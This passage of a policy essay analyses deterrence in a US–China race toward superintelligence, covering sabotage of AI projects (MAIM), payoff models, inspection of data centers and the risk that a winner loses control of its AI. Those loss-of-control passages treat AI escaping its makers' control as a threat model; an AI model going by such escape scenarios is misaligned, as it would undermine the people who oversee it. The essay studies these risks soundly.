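Estimates of the delay caused by the 2025 strikes vary almost as much. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites on June 13, and American aircraft struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on June 22. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". A preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, put the delay at a few months. CIA director John Ratcliffe said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and a Pentagon spokesman later gave a figure of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

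These officials were partly measuring different things, since rebuilding a large enrichment plant takes much longer than restarting a few centrifuges. No outsider could say for certain where Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium was after the attack, and a state that still has such material has less work left to build a weapon. Iran also suspended cooperation with the IAEA within two weeks, so the strikes made the program harder to monitor. This counts somewhat against the hope that threats of sabotage will lead to inspections.

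Both cases are imperfect guides to AI. Iran had only a few large enrichment sites and no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and it had lost much of its air defense by the time of the American strikes. China and the United States have many data centers, nuclear arsenals and modern defenses. But a delay of a few months could matter more in AI, where laboratories release new models several times a year, than in a nuclear program that had already lasted for decades. The strikes on Iran also show that attackers may disagree among themselves about what they have achieved, even after a successful attack with heavy bombs on sites they had studied for years.

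### What a delay is worth

Suppose that a rival has twelve months of work left. Each disruption stops the work for three months, and the saboteur can strike every six months, starting at once. In every six-month period the rival loses three months and works for three. He needs four such periods, so twelve months of work takes twenty-four. More generally, if W is the work remaining, d the delay from each disruption and t the time between disruptions, the time to finish is

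**T = W × t / (t − d)**

The formula is exact when the work fills a whole number of periods, and otherwise an approximation. With disruptions every six months, the result depends strongly on how much damage each one does:

| Delay from each disruption | Time to finish twelve months of work |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 18 months |
| 3 months | 24 months |
| 4 months | 36 months |
| 5 months | 72 months |
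| 6 months | Never |

Only the last row shows full denial. Near that row, one more month of damage per attack can double the time to finish. Abecassis and Hendrycks could therefore reach opposite conclusions about MAIM even if they disagreed only modestly about the effect of a single attack.

The model overstates the effect of sabotage because it assumes that each attack works as well as the last. Victims repair the weakness that let the attacker in, as Iran may have done after Stuxnet. If the three-month delay shrinks to two months at the second attack and one at the third, the rival finishes in 18 months rather than 24. To keep the delay at three months, the saboteur must find a new method each time or escalate toward physical strikes.

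Sabotage by both sides changes the outcome less than either might hope. Suppose the United States has 12 months of work left and China has 18, and each halves the other's speed. The United States still finishes first, after 24 months to China's 36, and its lead grows from six months to 12. China gains only if it uses the extra year before the United States finishes to steal the American models, to persuade Washington to stop, or to disrupt the American program more than its own is disrupted.

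A leader who expects delay rather than failure has much less reason to hold back. In the model of his decision, the chance of success (p) stays high, and he still gets his prize, a year later. Abecassis concludes that the attacker would be drawn toward punishment, meaning threats against assets outside AI, because sabotage alone does not hurt enough. Strategists usually consider punishment more likely than denial to escalate. MAIM might therefore lose the stability its supporters claim for it when they most need it to work.

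According to Hendrycks and Khoja, sabotage can be useful without preventing superintelligence. They want to delay destabilizing projects for some years, until governments can agree on limits that each can verify. This is a more modest aim than the original proposal's, and a delay of twelve months could serve it. If a rival hardens its program and refuses to negotiate despite repeated warnings, other states will at least have learned what it intends. However, the delay helps only if governments use it to negotiate, which may be hard for leaders who are sabotaging each other.

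Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would work, which he gets by multiplying three probabilities. The first is his 70 percent chance that China would come to fear being disempowered. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, which would take two successful disruptions in the example above. If that happens too, he gives a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The inputs are guesses, but they show that someone can think each step of MAIM is more likely than not and still expect the whole plan to fail.

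### Whether a leader would believe the threat

A state that is able to sabotage its rival's AI program may still hold back because it fears retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader considering a cyberattack on an American AI project might therefore choose to risk American supremacy rather than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite American warnings of this kind as proof that a vague threat can deter. If they are right, such warnings may also deter the cyberattacks that MAIM requires.

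Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are applying the wrong standard. MAD relied on the threat of retaliation, so it required weapons that would survive a first strike and a way to identify the attacker. MAIM relies on the threat of disrupting a project before it succeeds, so it needs neither. They add that a government may fear sabotage even if it could never prove who was responsible. This answers the complaint that the saboteur might be unable to strike back, but the more serious worry is that the victim will retaliate. Secrecy helps, since a victim may hesitate to retaliate if it is unsure who was responsible. But for the threat to work, the rival also has to know who will act and why, and a saboteur who makes that clear gives up some of the protection of secrecy.

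Custom is another obstacle, because most governments regard training an AI model as legitimate and bombing a data center as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja think this will change as officials grasp the danger. They write that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject the RAND team's description of MAIM as "unilateral and coercive", arguing that the state bidding for total dominance is the aggressor and the saboteur is defending itself. This may be right, but it would reduce the target's wish to retaliate only if the target's leaders accepted it, and a government that thinks it is building a commercial product will not.

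Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might dismiss another one. Escalating gradually could help, because a small act of sabotage is more convincing than a speech. But gradual escalation takes time, and Mazarr recalls the RAND team's warning that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack. The saboteur must therefore act early, when the evidence that the rival has crossed the line is weakest.

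### The risk of preventive attack

The threat could also cause the war it is meant to prevent. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework of the conditions that push governments to consider attacking a rival that might become much stronger through AGI. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concludes from the research, in his newsletter Import AI, that the race makes war more likely if leaders believe AI will be powerful. He sees a dilemma for experts, because persuading governments that AI will transform the world may also give them a reason to attack.

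The dilemma applies to MAIM. A leader who doubts that AI will bring supremacy is unlikely to risk a war to stop a rival's program, so his threat is not credible. If he becomes convinced that it will, his threat becomes credible, but he also has more reason to attack without waiting to see whether the threat works. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race and consider it especially plausible when a state can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals.

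Mazarr thinks MAIM would make this worse. He argues that the nuclear balance was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. He and his RAND colleagues feared that two governments watching each other for signs of a breakthrough would end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He would rather have Washington and Beijing promise not to attack each other's AI programs while making their own harder to attack. He also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, so no single moment would give either side a reason to strike.

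Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these dangers come from the race rather than from MAIM. They say that without agreed steps and regular talks, frightened states would still attack, but with less warning. They suggest that Russia, with a weak AI program of its own, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. They are right that the alternative to MAIM may not be peace. But their case is weaker if Mazarr is right about the pace of progress. Leaders who see no decisive moment coming may not consider an attack until someone announces a doctrine of sabotage and they start to prepare for it.

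### Fitting the threat to the leader

The four motives in the previous section call for different threats. Economic pressure suits a leader who wants growth, and a private warning suits one who wants national rank, because he could comply without appearing to give in. Threats are least useful against a leader who acts out of fear for his regime or for his country's position.

Public evidence suggests that Xi's main aims are growth and self-reliance. An American planner who trusted that evidence would probably start with a private warning that Washington will tighten chip and equipment controls if China fully automates AI research, and will leave them unchanged if it doesn't. The planner would reserve covert disruption for an actual violation and spare commercial data centers, so that Beijing could comply without giving up its plan to spread AI through the economy. The planner would also avoid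 threatening party rule or threatening strikes that Beijing had good reason to think Washington would never order.

For a Chinese planner, the rare-earth dispute is the best guide to how President Trump would respond to a threat. A threat to mineral supplies or American companies' sales is a threat to the growth and prestige that Trump seems to want from AI, and Beijing has already shown that it can carry one out. Sabotaging an American data center would more likely unite the public behind the AI race and make any retreat look like surrender.

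Both plans depend on pressure that takes months or years to take full effect. A laboratory can keep using the chips it already has, and companies can draw on stocks of minerals. A leader who expected to reach superintelligence within a few months could ignore either threat and hope to succeed before the full effect was felt.

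## Whether threats can work when the stake is AI supremacy

Threats to trade, chips or prestige may restrain a leader who wants those things more than he wants a lead in AI. A leader who believes that AI supremacy is within reach is a harder case. People who expect a race for that prize usually make some or all of these claims about it:

- Two countries cannot share it.
- A country that loses it never gets a second chance.
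- The winner is beyond punishment.
- A country that holds back hands the prize to its rival.

If the claims are true, threats that work in other disputes may fail in a dispute over AI supremacy. But the evidence for the claims is uneven, and a leader may believe one without believing the rest.

### Whether supremacy can be shared or reversed

Supremacy is indivisible by definition, since two states can't both dominate each other, but the technology that might produce it is divisible. Delaney points out that there is no fixed threshold where the first country to reach it wins everything, so a one-week lead might give the United States little power over China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the same point with numbered levels of capability. They suggest that a country whose AI is at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one that is only slightly behind.

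*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that if AI improved military power only gradually, other states could develop their own systems and keep up. A state could therefore gain a decisive lead only if the improvement were extremely rapid, and the argument for racing assumes it would be.

Whether the loser could recover depends on how fast it could catch up. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, and this monopoly did not give it lasting power over the Soviet Union. The comparison is imperfect because atomic bombs did not help anyone design better bombs, whereas AI already helps with AI research. But AI models are easier to steal than bomb factories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of security for AI developers, on which only the top level would keep out a well-resourced state that made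 the theft a priority. They write that most observers put AI companies at level two or three. A rival that stole a model could therefore follow close behind if it had enough chips and engineers.

An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design ever better AI systems, might let the leading country advance too fast for rivals to catch up, even by stealing its technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that it would also make loss of control more likely, in which case no country would have AI supremacy.

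### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

A country that lost the AI race would still have its nuclear weapons. If they still worked, it could punish the winner.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can subdue its rivals, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys their critical infrastructure, but cannot stop them from launching nuclear missiles. A state with a "strategic monopoly" can also neutralize their nuclear forces. AI might make this possible by revealing where submarines and mobile launchers are hidden, or by making missile defense nearly perfect. Katzke and Futerman regard an advantage as decisive only if it undermines the loser's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation.

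*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. In support, Delaney argues that a government can keep its nuclear command systems off any outside network, out of hackers' reach, and that an attack that disabled most of its arsenal might still leave dozens of warheads to launch in reply.

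Rendall and colleagues are less sure. They write that people who speculate about what a superintelligence could do to nuclear forces may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against confidence, but it is no more reason to think nuclear forces would fail than to think they would survive.

On present knowledge, a nuclear-armed state that lost the AI race could probably still retaliate for some time after its rival took the lead. That ability would protect it from invasion, but less well from a rival that took over its markets and won away its allies, because few people would believe a threat of nuclear war over those losses. Delaney also distinguishes being sure to prevail from being able to prevail with negligible damage to one's own side. If the United States won the race, it might be sure of defeating China and still decide against trying, because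 a few surviving Chinese warheads could reach American cities.

A leader who expects nuclear forces to survive the AI race should be easier to deter, because winning would be worth less to him and losing would be less terrible. A leader who expects them to fail has little reason to fear punishment after the race, since nobody could reach him if he won, and if he lost he would already be at his rival's mercy and further punishment would add little. Any punishment meant to influence him therefore has to begin during the race.

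### A worked example

Whether holding back would let the rival win depends on what the rival does. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader values winning at +100, his rival's victory at −100 and parity at 0. If he races, each side has an even chance of winning, so racing is worth 0. If he holds back while his rival races, he sees a 90 percent chance that the rival wins and a 10 percent chance of parity, so holding back is worth −90.

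A threat of punishment has to make up the difference of 90. If the leader sees a 30 percent chance that the other government would carry out the threat, the punishment must do him more than 300 units of harm, because 30 percent of 300 is 90. Such a punishment would be more than three times as bad for him as the rival's victory he is racing to prevent.

Now suppose that both sides agree to hold back and he sees only a 10 percent chance that his rival will cheat and win. Holding back is then worth −10 to him, and a punishment of about 34 is enough to deter him. The only change is in how he expects his rival to behave, since he finds the threat no more believable than before and wants supremacy just as much.

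More generally, let p be his chance of winning if he races and r the chance that his rival wins if he holds back. Let q be the probability he gives to the punishment and C its cost to him. With these values for victory and defeat, the doctrine's general inequality says that he holds back when

**qC > 100(2p − 1 + r)**

The less he believes the threat, the larger it has to be:

| Chance he gives to the punishment | Cost it must exceed if he alone holds back | Cost it must exceed if both hold back |
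|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 11 |
| 50% | 180 | 20 |
| 30% | 300 | 33 |
| 10% | 900 | 100 |

This trade-off is especially damaging in the one-sided case, because the most severe threats are usually the hardest to believe. Broad sanctions and the loss of advanced chips might plausibly hurt a leader a third as much as his rival's supremacy would. Hardly anything short of a major war would hurt him three times as much as that supremacy. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It never did, although China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A Chinese leader might reasonably doubt that Washington would take greater risks today over an AI program.

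Denial doesn't require him to believe in a terrible punishment, but it runs into the same difference between the two cases. Without any punishment, the formula shows that he holds back when

**p < (1 − r) / 2**

Sabotage has to cut his chance of winning from 50 percent to below 5 percent if he alone would be holding back, but only to below 45 percent if both would. Sabotage can also be combined with punishment. If he alone would be holding back and sabotage left him a 30 percent chance of winning, the punishment required would fall from 300 to about 167.

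These figures for denial assume that if he races and fails, his rival wins. But sabotage under MAIM is meant to leave nobody with supremacy. If failure returned him to parity, he could gain 100 by racing and would lose nothing by failing, while holding back would still carry some risk that his rival cheats. Denial would then never deter him, however well it worked, unless the attempt itself left him worse off or provoked his rival into racing too.

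Deterring a risk-acceptant leader requires an even larger punishment. If he counts the punishment at half its actual severity, it has to exceed 600 in the one-sided case and about 67 in the mutual one. The survival of nuclear forces reduces the punishment needed. If it lowered the value of winning to +40 and of losing to −40, deterring a leader who counted the punishment in full would require just over 120 in the one-sided case and about 14 in the mutual one.

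### Adding the fear of losing control

The example so far treats superintelligence as an ordinary weapon that its owner can control. Rendall and colleagues think a race carries three risks: losing to the rival, starting a war, and losing control of the AI. Earlier arms races carried the first two, but the third is new, and losing control would harm the winner as well as the loser.

Suppose that whoever wins has a 20 percent chance of losing control of its AI, an outcome worth −200 to both sides. On average, the leader's own victory is then worth only +40 to him, and his rival's victory is worth −120. The expected value of racing falls to −40, that of holding back alone to −108, and that of holding back together to −12.

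| What the leader expects | Value of racing | Value of holding back | Punishment needed at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival races, AI stays under control | 0 | −90 | Over 300 |
| Rival holds back, AI stays under control | 0 | −10 | About 34 |
| Rival races, 20% chance of losing control | −40 | −108 | About 227 |
| Rival holds back, 20% chance of losing control | −40 | −12 | None |

If a leader's rival holds back, his fear of losing control is enough to deter him from racing without a foreign threat. This holds even if he is willing to take risks and treats a loss of control as half as bad as it really is, because he then values racing at −20 and mutual restraint at −10. If his rival races, he races too, despite his fear.

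Holding back alone would hardly make him safer. If he races, somebody is certain to win, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent. If he holds back alone, the rival still wins nine times in ten, so the chance only falls to 18 percent. He would give up his own hope of victory to reduce the risk by two percentage points. With the other numbers unchanged, fear alone would stop him only if he thought the winner had more than an 82 percent chance of losing control. If both sides held back, the threshold would be about 5 percent.

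Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. They warn that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. The one-sided case shows how a leader could make that choice while taking the danger seriously and calculating correctly.

### When a leader dismisses the danger

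For a leader who thinks loss of control is science fiction, the payoffs in the first two rows of the table apply again. Mutual restraint no longer holds by itself, and he will hold back only if he fears a punishment of about 34. If a worried leader expects a dismissive one to race, he faces −40 if he races and −108 if he holds back, so he races as well. One dismissive government can therefore start a race that the other would have preferred to avoid. Rendall and colleagues describe a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several actors decides the outcome for everyone.

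A leader may also trust his own engineers and distrust his rival's. Suppose he is certain that he would keep control but thinks his rival would have a 20 percent chance of losing it. His own victory is worth +100 again, while the rival's is still worth −120. Racing comes to −10, slightly better than mutual restraint at −12, so he races unless he fears a punishment of about 7. If his rival is racing, the required punishment rises to about 327. That is more than it takes to deter a leader who dismisses the danger altogether, because this leader has an extra reason to stop a rival he considers careless from winning. He needs evidence that his own program is dangerous, since a general warning about superintelligence could make him more determined to race.

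Experts disagree so much that a leader can find advisers to support almost any of these beliefs. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which 40 percent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They expect policymakers who lack direct experience of superintelligence to dismiss it. Such disbelief makes a government less likely to start a preventive war, but also less careful with its own program.

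Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, think that fear is growing. They point to warnings from leading scientists and to polls, including one in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the calculation depends on the views of the people who decide, not those of scientists and the public. President Trump dismissed such fears well after most of those warnings. Xi's remark about unprecedented risks is more encouraging, but it doesn't show that he meant loss of control, or that he would give up a lead to avoid it.

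### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Scholars of AI competition often describe the choice between racing and holding back as either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will race. Preventing a race with threats is much harder in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side is tempted to race even when it doesn't fear that the other will.

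Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma, which is how they think people who favor racing see the situation, and change its payoffs in three steps. They warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size.

| Outcome for one country | View of those who favor racing | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting that the winner dominates | After counting the benefits of cooperation |
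|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dangers of a race make racing together less attractive to both sides, but each is still tempted to race alone. That temptation disappears only when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for winning, arguing that a lead may be too small or brief to give lasting power. Raising the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 then produces a clear trust dilemma. For a planner, this last step is the weakest, because it assumes that the two governments can cooperate well enough to make AI safer, and planners usually turn to deterrence when they doubt this.

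In every column, a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing than by holding back alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recognize this and take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic and argue that racing makes a country's rival more likely to race too. The argument is persuasive if the race has not begun, but less useful to a leader whose intelligence service reports that it has. In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought it had not begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and many leading models were free to download.

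Katzke and Futerman reach the same game by a different argument. They accept the assumptions that Americans use to justify racing: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that, if these hold, a race endangers even the country that wins it. Rivals might attack the project before it is finished. An AI powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it. Whoever commanded it would have enough power to end democracy at home.

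This argument has the advantage of not requiring Katzke and Futerman to estimate how likely loss of control is. But a leader can accept that the danger would be enormous and still race because he thinks it is so unlikely. They reply that a decisive advantage requires very rapid progress, which is when control should be hardest to keep. If so, a leader who expects total victory has more reason than others to expect disaster. This is a good reply to a leader who follows the logic, but it does less to persuade one who believes his own engineers when they say they can keep control.

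The worked example fits both papers when it includes the fear of losing control, because mutual restraint (−12) is then better than racing (−40), and racing is better than holding back alone (−108). Without that fear, it isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because the leader prefers the race (0) to mutual restraint (−10). The race gives him an even chance of winning, while under mutual restraint he can't win and might still lose. He would reject an agreement unless a threat gave him a reason to accept it.

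Roussel and colleagues built a fuller model, with two states that can differ in strength. Each can race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. They calculate how costly a loss of control would have to be for a state to pause if its rival pauses, and how costly if its rival races. Four situations result:

- Both states pause, because the expected cost of catastrophe is very high.
- Both race, because each fears being overtaken more than it fears catastrophe. This is likeliest when they are nearly level.
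- Each pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and races if it doesn't.
- The stronger state pauses and the weaker one races, hoping to overtake it.

A pause is easier to sustain if the winner's advantage is smaller, or if there is some uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. Both findings match the simpler example. The fourth situation does not arise in that example, because both sides have an even chance. The fourth situation suggests that a threat may matter most to the state that is behind. At present that would be China, although there is little public evidence that Beijing is preparing such a gamble.

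The model also treats a pause more favorably than the worked example does. In the model, a state that pauses keeps working as safely as possible, so a strong enough leader can pause and still win. A red line that stopped the most important research would set a state back more. The 15 percent figure is a judgment based on surveys of researchers, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed. KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI summarizes the work in *The Selfish Moratorium*, which claims only that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest under certain conditions. It treats whether those conditions exist today as a separate question.

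### A leader who wants to dominate

Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek security, a view known as defensive realism. They have good reason to, because Americans who favor racing usually say they want to prevent Chinese domination rather than to dominate China. But planners can't assume that every rival leader thinks this way.

A leader who wants dominance sees parity as a kind of defeat. Suppose he values it at −50 instead of 0. If he has no fear of losing control, mutual restraint is worth −55 to him, and the punishment needed to deter him rises from about 34 to about 184. If he sees a 20 percent chance of losing control, mutual restraint is worth −57 and racing is worth −40, so he races, whereas a security-seeking leader with the same fear would hold back. A punishment of about 57 would still deter the leader who wants dominance.

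A leader who wants AI dominance is harder, but not impossible, to deter. A rival's promise to stop if he does matters less to him because it offers only equality, which he doesn't want. Deterrence therefore has to rely more on threats and on his own fear of losing control of the AI.

The domestic effects of superintelligence could make this worse. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power as a danger because it threatens democracy, and a citizen or legislator would agree. But an autocrat, or an elected leader who disliked sharing power, might see it as a benefit.

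Neither Washington nor Beijing clearly fits this description. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that either has consistently behaved as if it were racing, though they quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!". Delaney thinks that if American leaders did seek dominance in earnest, they might accept a risk of war that leaders seeking security would refuse. A planner in Beijing who heard only the slogans could easily conclude that American leaders already seek dominance in earnest.

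### Payne's test

In theory, some combination of threat and credibility will always deter a leader whose values are finite. Payne first asks whether the opponent is weighing costs and benefits in a way that outsiders can influence at all. He argues that deterrence works only if the opponent has "space" in his decision-making to stand back from what he wants to do. Leaders may lack that space for reasons of faith, ideology, national honor or personal need.

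Payne's examples include the islanders of Melos, who refused to submit to Athens in 416 BC although they were hopelessly outnumbered. The Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Another is Adolf Hitler in his bunker in 1945, whose orders seemed intended to help destroy Germany. But Payne also lists Hitler's march into the Rhineland in 1936, which is a poor example. According to his interpreter, Hitler later admitted that his troops would have had to withdraw if the French had marched in. He may have been able to retreat, but nobody forced him to. A planner who mistakes a successful gamble like this for fanaticism will give up on deterrence too early.

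Payne's questions for recognizing such an opponent fall into four groups. Applied to a leader who seeks AI supremacy, they give mixed answers.

Payne asks whether the deterring government knows whom it has to reach and can reach them reliably. For China the answer is probably yes, because Xi and a few colleagues can stop a laboratory. The answer is less clear for the United States, because a message to the president may not determine what the companies do.

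He also asks whether the opponent understands the red line and fears the consequences of crossing it. A leader may understand a ban on fully automated AI research but not know how close his own laboratories are to violating it. If he thinks victory will put him beyond punishment, he will fear only punishment that could come before he wins.

For Payne, a threat is credible if the government making it could carry it out and the opponent believes it would. A threat to tighten chip controls meets both conditions. But an opponent probably wouldn't believe that a government would carry out punishments as severe as the one-sided case requires.

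The hardest condition to judge is whether the opponent has room to stand back. Payne mentions both pragmatism and the "felt freedom" to stand down, and a leader may have one without the other. A frightened leader may be pragmatic but feel unable to stop because he expects his rival to win if he does. His rival can give him room by stopping too. A leader who regards supremacy as his nation's destiny or his own may be free to stop but never consider it.

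A leader who has accepted less than victory in other disputes could probably do so again, while one who has promised his public nothing short of victory has made retreat harder. Retreat is easier if he can present a halt to AI development as his own decision, for example as a safety measure. Trump and Xi both seem to have some room to back down, since both did so in the rare-earth dispute, though neither thought his country's survival depended on it.

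If even one of the answers is no, Payne writes, deterrence is likely to have reduced prospects, and if many are, a government may need another strategy. He gives the example of an opponent whom only physical control would stop. That alternative is much less useful against a nuclear-armed rival, because neither Washington nor Beijing could take physical control of the other without unbearable losses. A government that thought the rival leader had no room to back down could still use sabotage and its own defenses. It could also direct its messages to the generals, officials and engineers who would have to carry out his orders, since some of them may have the room that he lacks.

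## Making restraint acceptable to the rival

Encouraging restraint, the doctrine's third way to deter, means improving what a leader expects to happen if he holds back. U.S. Strategic Command requires only that the adversary find that outcome acceptable, not that he like it. Planners can add to the benefits of restraint or reduce its costs. One way to do the latter, the command suggests, is to change how American forces operate in a war, so that the adversary doesn't mistake a limited campaign for the start of a larger one and escalate as his "least bad alternative".

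Both methods apply to AI. A government can offer its rival something in return for restraint, or run its own AI program in a way that gives the rival less to fear. The command thinks planners can often find benefits to offer that require little sacrifice from the United States, but in AI the most persuasive assurance probably also requires the largest sacrifice.

### Fitting the assurance to the stake

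A leader who fears the rival's program needs to see limits on that program. A promise to use superintelligence only peacefully wouldn't be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja write that such a promise from the United States wouldn't reassure Russia, because the Americans would still have the power to break it. The limits can still leave one side ahead. An American government could promise to keep its lead too small for domination, for example by never handing AI research over entirely to AI systems. Beijing would dislike remaining second but might accept it.

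A leader who wants growth needs a share of the benefits. MIRI calls for research into combining threats with credible promises of this kind. Washington could offer access to AI services, cooperation on medical research or looser export controls. Offering chips is awkward, because a laboratory could use them to train the forbidden model and Beijing may not want them much. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy under license, while it tried to develop its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Chipmaking equipment would suit Xi's goal of self-reliance better, but Washington would lose much of its leverage by selling it.

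Recognition is the easiest thing to offer a leader who cares about rank. Governments can show it by announcing limits jointly, accepting identical duties and sending equal numbers of inspectors. Careless remarks can undo some of this. After meeting Xi in November, Trump told reporters that the United States led in AI and China was second (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

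A leader who fears for his regime needs a promise of non-interference. Washington could promise not to use AI to spread propaganda against the Communist Party or to break into the networks of China's domestic security services. Washington would give up little if it had no such plans. But Beijing would find the promise very hard to verify, because subversion is secret and its early stages look like ordinary spying. Saddam Hussein did not believe that America's war aims were limited in 1991, which suggests that a general promise may achieve little. A promise not to commit particular acts is somewhat better, since the victim might notice a violation.

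A leader who seeks dominance would refuse the limits, because they would hold him at or near parity and he would not value recognition as an equal. He could accept trade and non-interference while he kept racing, so accepting them would reveal little about his aims. Likewise, if American leaders want lasting dominance over China, they have no honest assurance to offer a Chinese leader who fears it.

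### Why the promises are hard to believe

Both governments say they want to lead. On November 20, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said of the AI race, "We must stay ahead." Trump repeated the same day that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. MIRI sees a clear Chinese intent to use science and technology to match or exceed the United States in every field. A leader who expects AI to bring supremacy may miss the difference between leading and dominating. American executives have encouraged that expectation. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

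Private companies make an American promise harder to keep. Strategic Command points out that tight control over American forces may be essential to convince an adversary that Washington's aims are limited. The president has no comparable control over AI laboratories, so a company could break a promise he sincerely made to Xi. To prevent this he would need binding rules, but he opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese government has more control over its companies, but China has fewer independent journalists and watchdogs who might expose a violation.

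A government that controlled every known laboratory could still have a secret one. In September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Chinese analysts will probably assume that much of the command's work is secret, and American analysts will probably assume the same about the Chinese military's work.

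A leader's promise may also last only as long as that leader stays in office. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they were "never going to have a problem" while both remained in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He meant this as reassurance, but his term ends in January 2029. A treaty would last longer, but it would need the consent of two thirds of the Senate, and a later president could still withdraw.

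Policy can change quickly even under one president. Trump allowed sales of the H20 and H200 chips in 2025. On November 16, 2026, three days before he met Xi, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. Trump then suggested that exporting advanced chips had been "destructive", according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. If Washington promised China a share of AI's benefits, a Chinese leader would have good reason to ask how long the offer would last.

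### What inspectors could check

If neither side can rely on the other's word, each needs a way to see what the other is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections of data centers and checks on where chips are located. They describe work on these methods as early but promising.

One way to locate a chip is to time its reply to a signal from a server in a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be no more than 300 kilometers from the server. This can show that a chip is roughly where its owner says it is, but not what it is computing. If someone smuggles the chip away and disconnects it, inspectors learn only that it is missing.

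The table below sets out what inspectors could learn with each side's cooperation, and what they could still miss.

| Object of inspection | What inspectors could establish | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many a country has declared, and roughly where they are | Smuggled or undeclared chips, and the work any chip is doing |
| Data centers | Size, power use and ownership | Small sites that share a task, and forbidden work among ordinary commercial jobs |
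| Large training runs | How much computing power a run used, if the laboratory opens its records | Better algorithms, later improvements to a model, and stolen models |
| Human approval of AI research | Who made which decisions, if inspectors can read records and question staff | Approvals that people gave without thinking, and false records |

A limit on fully automated research depends mostly on the checks in the last row, which are the most intrusive. A laboratory would fear that foreign inspectors would steal its methods or pick out targets for sabotage. In principle, an AI inspector could read the records on the laboratory's own computers and report only whether the laboratory had complied. Both governments would then have to trust the AI inspector and whoever built it.

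Rendall and colleagues write that advanced AI might help monitor arms control agreements, but they warn that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Inspectors would learn less about Chinese AI by counting every chip in China than they would learn about a nuclear arsenal by counting its missiles.

Imperfect inspection can still be valuable. Take the earlier example of a leader who gives himself an even chance of winning a race, values defeat at −100 and sees a 30 percent chance that he would be punished for racing. Suppose he thinks his rival has a 50 percent chance of cheating on an agreement, and that cheating leads to victory unless inspectors catch it in time. If they catch a share d of all cheating, the chance that the rival cheats and wins is

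**r = 0.5 × (1 − d)**

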